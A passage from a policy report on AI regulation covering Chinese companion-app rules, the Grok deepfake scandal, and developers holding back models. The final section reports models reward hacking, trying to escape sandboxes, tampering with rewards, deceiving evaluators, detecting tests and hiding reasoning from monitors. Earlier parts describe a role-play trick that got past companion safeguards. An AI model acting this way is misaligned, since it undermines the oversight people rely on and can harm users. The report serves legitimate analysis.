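The third large change narrowed the consent rule for training data. Chinese companies normally train on their users' conversations unless a user opts out. The draft would have required each user's separate consent, which Geopolitechs thought would make such data almost impossible to obtain. Singer and Sheehan predicted in February that officials would soften or remove the clause. The final version requires separate consent only for conversations that count as sensitive personal information. Much of what people tell a companion, such as details about their health, may still qualify.

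Officials dropped a ban on imitating the relatives of elderly users. They also dropped a guardian's right to have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had asked what a company should do if a parent wanted to delete a 15-year-old's chats and the child firmly objected.

The final text also made some rules stricter. The draft would have let minors have an emotional companion if a guardian agreed, but the final text forbids virtual partners and relatives for minors even with a guardian's consent. The draft contained no fines. The consultation therefore removed the duties that were hardest for companies to carry out, or that would have made them give up the most data, and added a flat ban on virtual partners and relatives for children.

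### When does a conversation become emotional?

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, proposed a test for emotional interaction while the draft was open for comment. A dialogue counts as emotional interaction if it meets two of three criteria: the AI's emotion recognition is active, what it recognises affects the model's output, and the model shows a "structured empathetic style".

The test looks at behaviour, so a company could not escape it by calling its companion an assistant. But a customer-service bot that detects an angry caller and changes its answers meets the first two criteria, though hardly anyone would call it a companion. A companion built on an ordinary language model may also have no separate function for recognising emotions, because the same network that detects sadness in a message also writes the reply. Engineers could disagree about whether that capability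 is "active".

The final Measures instead made duration the deciding factor but set no minimum. In an interview in Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who has defended China's step-by-step approach to AI rules, said that a tool becomes covered if it quietly adds an emotional memory and drifts into companionship. Zhang also said the hardest part of the Measures was the lack of any measurable threshold for inducing addiction or for when a person must step in. TC260 had called for proposals for an accompanying standard by February, but companies had to comply in July without numerical thresholds.

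Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also criticise the definitions and the way the Measures identify vulnerable people. They want providers to consider a user's mental condition. The present rule gives minors and the elderly special protection, but a severely depressed 30-year-old gets only the protection given to every adult. Following this advice, however, would require companion apps to collect even more intimate information than they do now.

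### Large platforms removed everything

The companies behind three of China's biggest AI apps responded to the uncertainty by removing custom characters. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba removed them from Doubao and Qwen on 15 July. Doubao users had until 15 October to recover their data. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen had 166 million, although only some of them used characters. The companies call these characters *zhinengti*, which also means "agent", so some people abroad thought China was retreating from AI agents that carry out tasks. Maynard explains the confusion in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*.

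The Measures did not require platforms to shut the whole feature. They could have kept characters that only helped with work or study. Zhang Linghan thinks they shut everything to be safe because they could not check the huge number of characters users had made. Huxiu's *AI伴侣监管新规生效* (2026) adds that sorting the characters would have been expensive, three months was too short, and companions earned very little. Paying users of MiniMax's companion apps spent about $5 each, compared with $56 for its video tool. If companions had been profitable, the platforms might well have responded more carefully to the same vague wording.

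Just Security describes users who lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives or partners and trained for years to speak in a familiar voice. They had about ten days' notice. Some parents were relieved. A 16-year-old boy in Henan, who had talked to Doubao about problems he could not take to anyone else, stopped using its companions when the feature closed, according to Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*. By the rule's own standard, this was a success, but nobody has reported whether he found someone else to talk to.

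Many other users moved to different services. ByteDance pointed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and rival companies advertised to attract them. A 25-year-old doctoral student told El País, in an interview that Rzeczpospolita quotes, that she had built a private companion on Anthropic's Claude. Claude is not officially available in China, so she reaches it through a virtual private network.

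### What testers found in the companion apps

On the eve of the Measures, Southern Metropolis Daily tested ten companion apps for *AI拟人化新规前夜* (2026). All ten had a minor mode, but none fully blocked intimate role-play in it. Only two had any way to verify a minor's age. When the tester asked characters to be a boyfriend, several refused, saying that the user was too young or that they hardly knew each other. The tester then typed a stage direction saying that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other, and the characters played along. The safeguards checked one message at a time, so they missed a relationship that developed over many. China's chatbot tests also miss this because they score single answers.

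Soon after the Measures took effect, companion apps made some changes that an inspector can check quickly. Beijing Daily found that EVE and MoMood now required adults to prove their identity. Xingye required a guardian's details for its minor mode and locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Zhumengdao limited minors to 40 minutes a day. Maoxiang and Zhumengdao added two-hour reminders.

Age checks remained weak. Beijing Daily's *"AI陪伴"新规落地* (2026) reports that new users could still start chatting on Maoxiang, Xingye or Zhumengdao without proving who they were. When the reporter claimed to be 13, Maoxiang displayed a warning, but other users found they could close it and carry on. Even a strict minor mode does little to protect children if they can avoid entering it.

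A month later, Beijing News's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) described a ninth-grade girl who had used one companion app for two years and nine months. She had four accounts, three of them registered as adult accounts. The adult mode had no time limit, and she said she could easily send more than 1,000 messages in one session with a character she liked. A child can register with a parent's number, even though China's national identity system ought to make age checks easier than in America.

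The ban on inducing dependence seems to have changed even less. After about ten exchanges on Xingye, the Beijing Daily tester received a message that a new document had appeared and might be about them. Reading it cost 400 of the app's "diamonds", or 4 yuan. The tester also called the number on Xingye's website for reporting harmful content, but it was out of service.

### Enforcement since July

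Journalists prompted much of the known enforcement, and some of it came before the Measures applied. Southern Metropolis Daily published an investigation of companion apps in May. By 28 May, the cyberspace office of a district in Hangzhou had pressed one of them, EchoMe, to leave the app stores and correct its faults. EchoMe was still unavailable there in late July. MoMood suspended its own service for two months. Shanghai's regulator reported removing more than 14,000 user-made characters in a wider campaign against abuses of AI.

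On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (Peng, 2026) reports that its targets included AI apps whose characters produced suggestive or vulgar content, and that officials would also check how easily children could leave minor mode. The campaign should have ended by December.

No fine under the Measures appears to have become public by early December 2026. The authorities also do not seem to have released figures on emotional dependence or self-harm among users, or on how often companies have called an emergency contact. Regulators will receive some of this information in the safety assessments, but the Measures do not oblige anyone to publish it. The evidence so far shows that China's rule changed products, but it is unknown whether the rule has prevented any deaths or made anyone less dependent.

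The Measures also do not apply outside China. In November 2026 ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that characters on Talkie, MiniMax's overseas app, had sent sexually inappropriate and abusive messages to children. The app had around 11 million monthly users and was rated 18+, but it let users state their own age. Apple removed it worldwide within about two days, according to *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (Singh, 2026). Apple was under no order to do so, and neither Chinese nor American regulators had stopped the app before then.

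### The American laws

California's SB 243 was signed in October 2025, before China had even released its draft rules, and took effect at the start of 2026. Singer and Sheehan think the similarities between the two may not be a coincidence, since Chinese specialists follow American rules closely and borrow what they find useful.

| | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is AI | Always | When a reasonable person might think otherwise |
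| Break reminder | After two hours, for everyone | Every three hours, for known minors |
| Suicide risk | Intervene and alert a contact | Follow a protocol and refer to crisis services |
| Children | No virtual partners or relatives | Safeguards against sexually explicit material |
| Inducing dependence | Forbidden at any age | No general ban |
| Enforcement | Regulators and app stores | Lawsuits by users who were harmed |

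The last row explains much of the rest of the table. California can give companies more freedom over how to prevent self-harm because a user can sue for damages if a company fails. The sums can be far larger than any in the Chinese Measures. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child safety on Facebook and Instagram that the state's attorney general had brought under other laws. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which the public would not get from a break reminder or an assessment filed with a regulator. But a family can sue only after the harm has happened, and may then wait years for a result.

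New York also passed an early law on AI companions, which requires services to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are talking to a machine. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluated the safety of companion chatbots. Just Security found that nearly a year later, the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action.

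New York went much further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars chatbots from offering companion features to anyone under 18. Lianhe Zaobao's *纽约州立法严限AI伴侣功能* calls it one of the broadest American measures on consumer AI so far. The law covers ChatGPT as well as specialist apps. Chatbots may not lead a minor to believe that they are alive, have feelings or share a personal bond, and may not present their output as their own opinion. Operators must take reasonable steps to check ages and must withhold the listed features until they have confirmed that a user is an adult.

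On that last point New York is stricter than China, where a provider must switch a user to minor mode only after identifying the user as a minor. The usual contrast between a market-driven America and a state-driven China does not explain this difference. The technology industry objects that New York's definitions are too broad and that the law could deprive young people of tools for learning. The concern about learning tools is fair, because Doubao and Qwen showed how companies may respond to a broad definition.

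### What companies did themselves

OpenAI introduced parental controls in ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published that October, estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A similar share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had roughly 800 million weekly users, so each share amounts to about 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to count, but the estimates, which no law required it to publish, give a better idea of the scale of the problem than anything Chinese regulators have released.

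In January 2026 OpenAI began to roll out software that guesses whether a user is under 18 from the account's behaviour, such as the hours it is active. For users it judges to be under 18, it restricts romantic role-play and content about self-harm. A version of ChatGPT for teenagers followed in August. OpenAI may notify linked parents in cases of acute distress. This resembles the Chinese duty to call an emergency contact, except that OpenAI decides when to do it. Much of this came after lawsuits had begun and legislators had taken an interest, so OpenAI was probably responding at least in part to outside pressure.

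The big developers' frontier safety frameworks missed the harms of AI companions because they are designed to test whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a suicide is far below that threshold. Even a fairly weak model without dangerous capabilities can create emotional dependence if it has a persona and a memory and constantly agrees with its user. The harm becomes apparent only after someone vulnerable has used the model for weeks.

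Developers' other safety tests also had gaps. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much, and later admitted that none of its pre-release evaluations had specifically tracked this behaviour. In the October post it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests for future models. Character.AI was a companion business rather than a frontier developer, so even a perfect framework at the leading laboratories would not have covered it.

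Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. The announcement came a year after the Florida lawsuit and about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 243. ČT24's *Apple stáhl z obchodu AI společníka Talkie* reports that New York's attorney general found that an account registered to a 14-year-old had been able to access sexual role-play and instructions for making weapons. Better age checks would not have helped in that case, because the service already had a child's age on file.

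According to Huxiu, the company had 20 million monthly users in 2025 but only about $30 million in revenue, or $1.50 per user. It declared bankruptcy in October 2026, while still facing several lawsuits over its chatbots' interactions with minors.

Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may suit continuing harms to individuals, while detailed rules may suit larger threats. Character.AI's bankruptcy exposes a weakness in using liability this way, because a lawsuit can compensate a family only if the company still has money. Anyone with an unsettled claim against the company will probably have to pursue it alongside the other creditors.

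## Sexual deepfakes from Grok and China's labelling rules

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. In late 2025, anyone on X could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. Late that December, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

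Deepfakes, realistic AI-made pictures of real people, were already common on specialist websites before Grok gave everyone on a major social network a tool for making them. One of the largest sites, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

### How many images

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimate that at least 41 percent of the Grok images were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million in total. The New York Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand.

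The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and estimated a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Even if the group classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

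Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives 23,000 as a minimum and calls all of these images child sexual abuse material. The estimate supports neither claim, because 23,000 is the middle of a range and the group's definition of "sexualised", which included swimwear, is wider than many legal definitions.

Neither estimate measures consent. Some of the adults may have been imaginary, or may have asked for the picture themselves, as Musk presumably did. But both counts leave out images people made privately in Grok's own app and website.

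### What xAI's safeguards covered

xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The model followed a looser rule. It usually refused to produce nudity but agreed to put the people in photographs into revealing clothes, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains. Most of the abuse went through that gap. xAI also had a frontier safety framework, but like other developers' frameworks it was aimed at catastrophes.

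Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The company had also advertised a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator, so it knew about the demand.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) should have made X look for the problem, because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services every year. This makes it a management-based rule. X had produced three annual reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that the reports had to cover Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it.

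### How governments responded

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X | 5 |
| 8 January | X restricts Grok's image tool there to paying users | 8 |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | 10 |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | 11 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 12 |
| 14 January | X bars its Grok account from showing real people in revealing clothes | 14 |
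| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | 26 |
| 1 February | Indonesia announces that it is restoring access | 32 |
| 2 December | The EU ban on "nudification" tools begins to apply | 336 |

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks and Indonesia after about three, both having received promises from X. Indonesia reserved the right to suspend the service again (RTHK, 2026, *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*).

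The blocks were quick, but they also cut off people who used Grok to write emails or check their homework. They could not stop someone in another country from using Grok to undress an Indonesian woman in a photograph.

Ofcom gave X four days to explain itself and opened its case three days after the deadline. Before it can impose a fine, it has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply. The fine can reach £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok using their own accounts. By mid-October, nine months into the case, it had not issued a provisional decision, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found a separate fault that let unverified accounts see some pornography, and X then fixed the fault.

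The Commission moved at a similar pace. On 5 January its spokesman called the images "illegal" and "appalling" (Fortune, 2026), and that week it ordered X to preserve its documents on Grok. By early December it had fined only two companies under the DSA, neither over Grok, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. One was X, which it had fined in December 2025.

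Governments could react within days because the harm was so visible. Grok posted the pictures in public, where researchers could count them and victims could find them. One company ran both the tool and the network, and could change the tool for everyone at once. Few harms from AI are so easy to see or trace, so the speed of their response in January 2026 is a poor guide to how quickly states would notice a danger inside a laboratory.

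### What xAI changed, and whether it lasted

The paywall came three days after Ofcom first made contact, though some accounts date the paywall to 9 January. It sharply cut the number of images, but paying users could still make them. By the time X announced the wider restriction on 14 January, two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its case and California had begun an inquiry. These events were so close together that it is impossible to say which prompted the company to act, but it made both changes before any regulator had ruled that it had broken the law.

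On X, the second change largely worked. Conger and her colleagues found that Grok's account now ignored most requests to show people in bikinis, although it still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Many of the old pictures stayed up. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January.

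Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test of the chatbot itself, in which nine reporters asked for sexualised pictures of people who, they said, had not consented. According to a summary by Malwarebytes, a security company, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts, including 31 where the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later it complied with 29 of 43. With so few prompts, the fall from 82 to 67 percent could easily be chance.

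Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. A large AI company could therefore easily build this safeguard in early 2026, and lawmakers did not have to devise it.

Ofcom said in October that xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, had responded in January by blocking pictures of real people in revealing clothes on the standalone Grok service too. This is hard to reconcile with Reuters' findings, unless the block covered only some users or some kinds of request. Ofcom had no clear power to demand the block, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots and Ofcom could not investigate images made within standalone Grok. The company later agreed to further limits for British users, on pornography and on sexual conversations with its companion characters. It may have been more willing to cooperate because Ofcom was investigating X at the time.

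In June, WIRED found that Grok's service still hosted explicit deepfakes of famous women. xAI removed the ones WIRED found, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Deepfakes were no longer appearing publicly in large numbers, but outsiders still had to find many of the remaining failures for xAI.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

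The EU passed its new law unusually fast because a suitable bill was already under way. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. Parliament added a ban on nudification to its position in March 2026, and negotiators reached a deal in May. The law entered into force on 27 July (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026) and gave companies until 2 December to comply.

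The ban makes it illegal in the EU to sell or use AI systems for producing sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) adds that it is illegal to market a system without reasonable measures to prevent such material. This last rule matters most for Grok, because xAI built it for general use. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

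The EU's ban on nudify apps may not cover the pictures that prompted it. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*, the ban applies to images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity, but many of the victims in Grok's images appeared in bikinis or underwear. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

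NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over 6 million from the EU. The only site that seemed to be offline was governed by Estonian law. One afternoon is too short to test any law, but the operators had four months' notice and most evidently weren't deterred.

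National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia had yet to appoint a regulator, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta, through which people find nudification apps, what they were doing to keep them off their services (European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). This may well achieve more than pursuing the sites one by one, because a company that runs an app store is easy to contact and has a lot to lose.

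### China's rules on faces, voices and labels

China had binding rules for such tools nearly three years before the Grok scandal. The rules were partly a response to Zao, an app that let people put their own faces into film scenes and became hugely popular within days in August 2019. On 3 September the industry ministry summoned Momo, the company behind Zao, over the app's privacy terms and the risk of data leaks. In March 2021 the CAC and the police ministry had local officials summon eleven companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, about voice-chat apps and deepfakes.

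China's deep synthesis provisions, which regulate AI-generated media, took effect on 10 January 2023. A provider must verify its users' real identities, for example through a phone number, before letting them publish anything. It must also screen users' inputs and the resulting outputs, and keep records. If it offers face or voice editing, it must prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent.

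As written, China's rules cover what happened on X very well, but the provider only has to remind the user about consent, not check that anyone gave it. A man who wants to make a fake nude of a colleague can ignore the reminder. The identity check may deter him more, because the police could trace the picture to him.

China's rules did not keep undressing tools off the market, but they gave officials grounds to remove them without waiting for a new law. When the CAC announced a campaign against abuses of AI in April 2025, it listed "one-click undressing" among its targets, along with cloning faces and voices without permission. By June it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products of all kinds.

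The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, and a mandatory national standard sets out the details. AI-generated content that could mislead people needs a label they can see or hear. On an image, the height of the label's lettering must be at least 5 percent of the length of the image's shorter side. A video must show a label for at least two seconds at the start. The provider must also add a hidden label, containing a provider code and an item number, to the metadata stored with the file.

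Social networks must then check for the hidden label when somebody uploads a file. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no label but the user declares that AI made the content, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but they detect signs of AI, they mark it as suspected.

The labelling rules work best with users who aren't trying to hide that an image is AI-generated. On a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image, the visible label need only be 50 pixels tall, and anyone can crop it out if it is near an edge. A screenshot doesn't keep the original metadata, and many programs discard it when they convert a file. A watermark embedded in the pixels would be harder to remove, but the measures only encourage providers to add one. Providers may also omit the visible label at a user's request, if the user accepts responsibility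 for labelling and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. The measures forbid people from maliciously removing labels, but this helps only once someone has caught them.

A perfect label would also have done little for Grok's victims. An account named Grok posted the pictures, so everyone who saw them there knew AI had made them. Labels keep viewers from being fooled, but a woman is still humiliated when her colleagues pass round a fake nude of her, even if they know it is fake. The EU has required labels on deepfakes since August 2026 and still decided it needed a ban as well.

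Neither approach does much about people who run the software themselves. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, names the image generator Stable Diffusion and Alibaba's video generator Wan among the models behind the growing threat. Both have versions with open weights, which people can download and use without an identity check, and they can remove any code that adds a label.

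### Free speech and overreach

Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". Sarah Rogers, a US State Department official, said the government was considering a "Russia-style" ban on X to protect women from bikini pictures (City AM, *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*). The prime minister's office replied that it was fully committed to free speech and that Grok's content was unacceptable. Ofcom said it does not tell platforms which posts to remove (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom would need a court order to have X blocked, and the court would have to find the block proportionate.

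Rogers's objection is strong against blocking a whole network, where millions of people discuss politics. It is much weaker against making one company's tool refuse to undress strangers, because users can still say whatever they like about them. Satire is a harder case, because a crude cartoon of a minister in a bikini may be legitimate mockery, and X's present restriction would stop Grok from making a realistic version. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 6 percent of the pictures it studied showed public figures, about a third of them politicians.

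Some critics of the EU ban think it puts too much of the burden on victims. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that the person in the picture has to be identifiable. The researcher Silvia Semenzin thinks whoever created or shared the image should have to prove they had consent. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the DSA. That is a fair criticism of how the Commission has handled X, but the DSA regulates platforms and other online intermediaries, while the ban also covers nudification tools that aren't connected to a social network.

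China's rules carry the greater risk to free expression. The deep synthesis provisions also prohibit content that harms the country's image. The identity checks and records that could expose a man who made a fake nude image of his colleague would work equally well against someone who made a video mocking the Communist Party.

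## Companies that hold back their own models

Anyone on X could see what Grok was doing to people's photographs, so governments could react within days. But when a model develops a dangerous ability in training, only its developer can notice, and neither China nor the United States requires companies to show officials a model at that stage. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily held back models. The same year, outside evaluators got an unusually close look at how such companies judge themselves.

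### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading developers soon wrote their own. These frameworks differ in their details but follow much the same procedure.

A developer first names an ability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, such as the point where a model would give real help to someone with only basic scientific training. To check whether a new model has reached it, testers ask the model expert questions, set it laboratory problems, or compare novices who use it with novices who have only the internet. If the model reaches the threshold, or comes too close for testers to be sure it hasn't, the developer adds safeguards. These usually include filters that block dangerous answers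 and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Senior managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release, and the company publishes a report.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first Anthropic model to trigger the stricter protections that the company calls AI Safety Level 3. Testers thought it might help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold for these protections, so it applied them as a precaution.

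Such a framework is a management-based rule that a company writes for itself. It lacks the main feature of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which a public agency had to approve a company's rules and breaking them was an offence.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

The leading American developers worry about similar dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for much the same dangers and adds harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

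All three companies keep the final decision in-house. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make it. At OpenAI, top managers decide based on advice from an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees them. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies review a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. It had dropped that promise by the time it applied the third level to Opus 4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic published the change, but in a marked-up copy that few people would read. In February 2026, as TIME reported, it went further and gave up its pledge to stop training whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

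OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI has promised to announce any such change. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) treats this clause as a sign of how competition weakens such promises. The clause has some justification, because a careful company that stops alone may lose its customers to a careless one. But if every developer reserves the same right, the least careful of the serious competitors ends up setting the standard for all of them.

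### Mythos and what happened during its training

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, mainly ones that build or maintain widely used software. The model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

No regulator was testing for this ability. The Chinese filing tests check single answers for forbidden content, and American law required no checks before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names cyber attacks as a risk but leaves the testing to developers.

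Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The restriction applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's staff were already using the model in their work, so it did not address the risks of internal use.

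Anthropic had caught a different problem in Mythos two months before the announcement. The company was training the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. Models sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model began leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training by returning to an earlier copy of the model, and changed the tasks.

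By spring Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model for its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty.

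To see how much training on tasks open to cheating mattered, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of them. The company then tested it in simulations where another AI model faked the results of the trained model's actions. The trained model tried to break out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what it can reach, and to attack other computer systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons to please a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly.

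This is good evidence that faults in training can produce dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic ran the experiment itself and the scenes were artificial. Officials would not have found the faults under any Chinese or American rule, because they never see the tasks companies use to train their models. Anthropic's own checks were also far from perfect. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and that summer the company disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests.

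### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model because of its results on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within the tasks it was permitted to do.

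This is the clearest case among the 2026 company decisions of a test stopping a release. The model would probably have passed China's filing tests, because they score one answer at a time. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked three dangers, and deception was not one of them, so the company stopped the release on grounds broader than its published capability thresholds.

The drawback for users was a short wait. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

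OpenAI made a less cautious choice about another model in the Astra line. It first paused its largest training run for a few weeks because the model was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. According to Rodriguez, the testers found that the model could tell it was in a test about half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less. They told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

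A company may hold back a model that clearly fails a safety test but still release one whose results are uncertain. Uncertain results are likely to become more common if models keep getting better at recognising tests. A framework can instead require positive evidence of safety before release, but that would delay many more models, including some that are harmless.

### Anthropic delays its next model

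On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

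WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment before it trained anything stronger, and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. No test had failed this time, and Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. No American or Chinese regulator inspects a developer's security before a training run, so nobody outside the company was looking for these flaws.

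Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is far less than six weeks, presumably because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues and rival companies carry on as before. The extra weeks could also make the next model harder to steal or less likely to deceive, but the estimate doesn't include those benefits and outsiders can't yet measure them.

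Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as research that makes models more capable.

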